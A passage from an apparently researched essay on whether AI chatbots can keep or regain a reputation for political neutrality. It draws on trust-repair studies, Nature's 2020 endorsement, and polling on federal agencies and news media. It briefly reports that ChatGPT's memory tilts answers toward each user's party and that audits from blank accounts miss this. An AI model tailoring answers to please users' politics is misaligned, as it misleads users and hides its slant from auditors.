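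Outside measurement has other limits. A developer can train its model to do well on known questions, and Sobel's reasoning suggests that a developer with something to hide would behave well during an audit. ChatGPT's memory shifts its answers slightly towards each user's party, so an audit from a blank account tests different answers from those users see. Auditors must also decide what neutrality requires. One may want equal space for both sides, while another may want answers that follow the weight of evidence even when it favours one party. The same answer on whether tax cuts pay for themselves would pass one standard and fail the other.

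Outsiders can show that a chatbot treats matched requests alike, or that a particular slant has shrunk since the last test, but they can't prove that it is neutral in every sense users care about.

### Answers that set out several views

A chatbot can also show balance in the answer itself. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test of this approach on people who distrust mainstream sources.

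Shreya Dubey and colleagues built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. Users picked headlines and read short summaries. In the first study, 84 people with a strong general belief in conspiracies trusted Infobot more than 93 people with a weak belief, and were more inclined to use such a tool again. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their belief that humans cause global warming, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people chosen for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. They got the same result.

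Dubey suggests that conspiracy believers saw Infobot as fair because it gave their views equal standing. This is plausible, but no participants used a version that offered only mainstream news for comparison. The believers might have trusted any chatbot more than the other participants did, or they may have liked finding articles that agreed with them. In the first study, they opened about as many mainstream articles as the other group but spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. Neither study reported that anyone changed their mind.

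The larger problem is that Infobot gave a hoax theory as much space as a scientific consensus. Dubey warns that balance on such a question "is not a neutral act in itself". These users would see an accurate chatbot as slanted, so making it look neutral to them would mean misleading everyone about the state of the science.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough version, with several personas that hold different views answering side by side. They hope this would make users compare arguments instead of accepting a single authoritative answer. They point out that most research on AI that represents several viewpoints relies on automated scores or expert ratings, so little is known about how real users would respond. Whoever picks the personas would also decide which views to include, so users who distrust the developer might distrust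 that choice instead.

### Trust that returns without any change

A chatbot deserves to regain trust in its neutrality if its answers have become less slanted or if the accusation was false. But most of the repairs researchers have tested consist of words, and a chatbot can produce the same words whether or not anything has changed. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective apology from a robot that can't do better will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

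Drew's self-correction was better evidence than an apology because it replaced a false claim with a true one. But a chatbot that readily admits mistakes about spinach may still give slanted answers about taxes.

Users can't easily tell a real fix from a good explanation, and the participants who received no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were in a similar position. People in those experiments tended to rely heavily on the LLM at first, before it had earned their trust, and to rely on it less only after they saw evidence of errors. A developer that fixes a slant without explaining the change may therefore win back fewer users than a rival that changes nothing but offers a good explanation.

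Showing improvement can still restore trust when users can see the results. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites research in which robots that demonstrably improved ended up more trusted than they were at the start. Users can usually see a robot's errors but often can't see a political slant, so repeated outside tests would have to provide the feedback they lack.

### The experiment nobody has run

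No known study has revealed an AI's slant, tried to repair the damage and then measured persuasion again. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants about ChatGPT's slant and measured the resulting loss of persuasion. They partly withdrew the warning at the end, which might have restored some trust, but they didn't have ChatGPT argue for anything afterwards.

A full test could start with their strong party warning. Researchers would then randomly assign half of the participants to receive an explanation and apology from the developer and, independently, assign half to a chatbot that had actually been rebalanced and the rest to the unchanged one. Everyone would discuss new claims, some that suited the supposed slant and some that went against it, and return a month later for another round. If people recovered trust for good reasons, the rebalanced chatbot would regain more influence than the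 unchanged one. If the apology worked equally well for both, half of the recovered trust would go to a chatbot that had not changed.

Such a study would need to be large. The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 0.34 points. If a repair recovered 44% of that, the same share of lost trust that the delivery robot's apology recovered, the gain would be about 0.15 points. Judging by the precision of DiGiuseppe and Robison's estimates, which came from groups of about 540 people, researchers would need roughly 1,500 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

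## What happened to other sources once seen as neutral

Experiments on trust repair are too short to show whether a lost reputation for neutrality returns over the years, but older institutions have publicly lost theirs. Pollsters have tracked trust in US federal agencies and the news media through several changes of government, and one experiment measured how much trust a scientific journal lost by taking a side in an election.

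### A journal that endorsed a candidate

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden and criticised Donald Trump's handling of COVID-19. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment on the endorsement's effects. Between July 28 and August 10, 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online who resembled the adult population in age, gender, race, region and education. Each read one of two short messages, chosen at random. One reported the endorsement and the editors' reasons, with a screenshot and a link. The other was about *Nature*'s new visual design.

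Participants then rated how well informed and how unbiased *Nature*'s editors were. Zhang also offered them articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so the information could have affected their health.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature*'s editors 0.85 standard deviations less informed and 0.63 more biased than did those who read about the design. They were also less likely to ask for *Nature*'s article (22.9% compared with 37.1%).

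After reading about the endorsement, Biden supporters rated the editors 0.11 standard deviations better informed. They also rated them 0.05 standard deviations less biased, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .15). If a journal's readers were evenly split between Biden and Trump supporters, such an endorsement would lower its average impartiality rating by about 0.29 standard deviations. The endorsement had no measurable effect on views of how Biden or Trump would handle COVID-19 or use scientific evidence, and Zhang's estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects.

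The journal's reputation for expertise fell more than its reputation for neutrality. The earlier model treats the two as separate, since editors who prefer Biden may know just as much about vaccines as before. Zhang's participants apparently didn't separate them, so people who come to see a chatbot as partisan may also think it is less accurate.

This can be reconciled with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which the strong party warning only slightly lowered trust in chatbots' reliability. They asked about chatbots in general, and Zhang likewise found a much smaller loss of trust in scientists in general than in *Nature*. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general had also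 fallen.

The damage was greatest among people who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone, as the model predicts. It occurred about nine months after the endorsement, so a revelation can still do harm long after the event. However, Zhang questioned people only once, so he doesn't know how long the effect lasted.

According to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023), *Nature*'s editors replied in March 2023, acknowledging that endorsements can reduce trust. They said that inaction has downsides too, that "silence was not an option" given Trump's record, and that they would speak out again when necessary. The Washington Policy Center, a think tank critical of the editors, says they endorsed a candidate again in 2024.

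Semafor's commentator objected that the editors had no evidence of changing even a few minds, and so no demonstrated benefit to weigh against the lost trust. The objection is fair, but Zhang ran the experiment after people had voted and had seen both men in office, so it can't show whether the endorsement persuaded anyone in 2020.

### Federal agencies under two presidents

AP-NORC asked people in its polls how much they trusted information about the government from federal agencies. The table shows the share who trusted it at least a moderate amount.

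| | 2020 (Trump in office) | 2024 (Biden in office) | 2026 (Trump in office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans regained all the trust they had lost since 2020, while Democrats' trust fell by 31 points. Both changes are far larger than sampling error could explain. The share expressing trust among all adults fell only from 48% to 44%, so the two changes are barely visible in the national figure.

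Republicans' trust in the agencies returned, most likely because they trusted the president and not because they had come to see the agencies as neutral. Almost twice as many Republicans trusted the agencies as before, even though the share who told AP-NORC that the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence over federal information rose from 45% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

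The recovery was also shallow, because nearly all of the increase came from Republicans who now had a moderate amount of trust in the agencies. Only 9% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in 2026, compared with 8% in 2024. Among Democrats, that share fell from 30% to 12%. (One of AP-NORC's summary slides wrongly says that the Republican rise from 26% to 49% was in people with a great deal or quite a bit of trust.)

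Swings of this size are new. In 2020, Democrats trusted the agencies slightly more than Republicans did, although a Republican was president. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) traces the wider gap in trust to Biden's presidency. It also describes changes at the agencies since Trump's return, including the departure of thousands of federal employees and new health advice that doctors dispute. Some Democrats may therefore be reacting to these changes rather than to the president's party.

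Trust didn't return on every subject. Only 29% of Republicans had strong trust in government certifications of election results in 2026, slightly more than in 2024, while the share among Democrats fell from 65% to 44%. About six in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents alike had little or no trust in federal advice on vaccines. Independents became more mistrustful of government information under Biden and stayed that way under Trump.

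Trust in official statistics seems less partisan. SSRS (2026), a polling company, found that the share of Americans who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53% to 47% in a year, but Republicans (53%) and Democrats (50%) did not differ significantly. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) cites a poll that asked people why they distrusted the government's economic statistics. Of these, 60% said the numbers didn't measure real people's experiences, and 35% said the numbers were being faked or manipulated. Much of this distrust is about the quality of the statistics, and a better explanation might reduce it more easily than it would reduce a suspicion of dishonesty.

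### Fifty years of trust in the news

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1972 whether they trust the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* reports that between 68% and 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the 1970s, and between 51% and 55% did around 2000. Fortune (2025) reports that the figure dropped to 44% in 2004 and has not returned to a majority since. It reached a record low of 28% in 2025.

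The latest reading, from September 2026, is 33%. Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, gives the figures by party:

| | Earlier high point | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 52% (late 1990s) | 8% | 22% |
| Democrats | 76% (2018) | 51% | 50% |

Republicans' trust nearly tripled in a year but is still less than half its late-1990s level. Independents' trust fell from 55% to 31% over the same period.

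The rebound may not last. Pew Research Center asks a milder question, whether people have at least some trust in information from national news organisations. The radio station Coast 93.1 reports that the share of Republicans with at least some trust rose from 40% to 53% in the six months to March 2025, which included Trump's return to office. A Pew researcher said it was hard to tell how much the change of administration had contributed. By September 2025 the share had fallen to 44%, according to Pew's *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites* (2025).

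*Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 62% of adults had at least some trust in this information in September 2026, up from 56% a year earlier but well below the 76% of 2016. Pew found a rise in both parties, whereas Gallup found none among Democrats. Gallup asks about fairness, so its less encouraging result is the closer measure of perceived neutrality.

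Democrats' trust in the media has recovered before. It fell to 51% in 2016, stayed between 68% and 76% from 2017 to 2022, and then dropped again. The rise came after Trump first took office, perhaps because Democrats wanted someone to hold him to account. As with the federal agencies, people may have trusted the media more because they saw it as useful to their own side.

Over those fifty years, the number of outlets grew, politicians attacked the press more often, and some coverage became more partisan. Gallup's figures show that an institution can go more than twenty years without regaining the trust of most of the public. Because no single revelation started the long decline, the figures don't show that one scandal can ruin a reputation permanently.

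People can also distrust "the media" while trusting a favourite channel. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about 48 news outlets and found that the most and least trusted had changed little from previous years, even as distrust of many outlets grew.

### Which pattern AI could follow

Neutral-seeming sources have lost trust in three ways. The news media suffered a lasting loss, *Nature* lost trust on one side and gained almost none on the other, and the federal agencies lost one party's trust and gained the other's. Only the evidence on *Nature* comes from an experiment. The categories also overlap, since the media have gained and lost partisan supporters too.

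AI could suffer a lasting loss of its reputation for neutrality, as the media did, if people come to distrust chatbots as a group, which Longoni and colleagues' findings suggest they might. But a developer can retrain a chatbot or rewrite its instructions much faster than a newspaper can replace its staff and change its habits, so a chatbot's slant need not last.

A chatbot might lose a reputation for neutrality more slowly than a newspaper, and regain it more slowly, because its conversations are private. Anyone can compare what a newspaper printed last year with today's edition. Chatbot users each see different answers, so it is harder for critics to prove a slant and harder for the developer to prove that the slant has gone.

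**Loss on one side.** If a company publicly had its chatbot endorse a candidate, the result would probably resemble *Nature*'s experience. A company with customers in both parties would have little to gain and much to lose. One that sells mainly to conservatives, such as Gab, could take their side with less to lose.

The comparison with *Nature* is weaker for a chatbot's ordinary answers, because *Nature* published one editorial for everyone. A chatbot that leans slightly towards each user's views, as ChatGPT did in the Princeton test, could avoid *Nature*'s losses without being neutral.

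**Exchange between sides.** Trust in the federal agencies shifted from one party's supporters to the other's when control of the government changed, on a publicly known date. The few owners of AI companies don't face elections, but they can sell a company or change their political allegiance. OpenAI's growing advantage among Republicans may be an early sign of a similar shift, though it concerns only the company's reputation. A new owner could also change a chatbot's politics within days by altering its instructions.

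A Democrat who distrusts the federal unemployment figures has no competing federal source to turn to, but one who distrusts Grok can switch to another chatbot in a minute. Supporters of each party might then settle on different chatbots, as they have begun to do with Grok and Perplexity on X.

Suppose that 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats trust each of two chatbots. Later, 90% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats trust the first, while 30% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats trust the second. If the parties are the same size, average trust in each chatbot is still 60%, and a poll about "AI" might show no change. But if trust matters to persuasion, neither chatbot could still correct a misconception equally well for both parties. To detect this change, pollsters would need to ask about chatbots by name and publish the answers by party.

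Switching protects users only if the alternatives are independent. If the government put pressure on all the main developers, or one owner bought several of them, people might see every chatbot as belonging to the party in power. Chatbots would then be more like the federal agencies, and which party's supporters trust them could change after each election.
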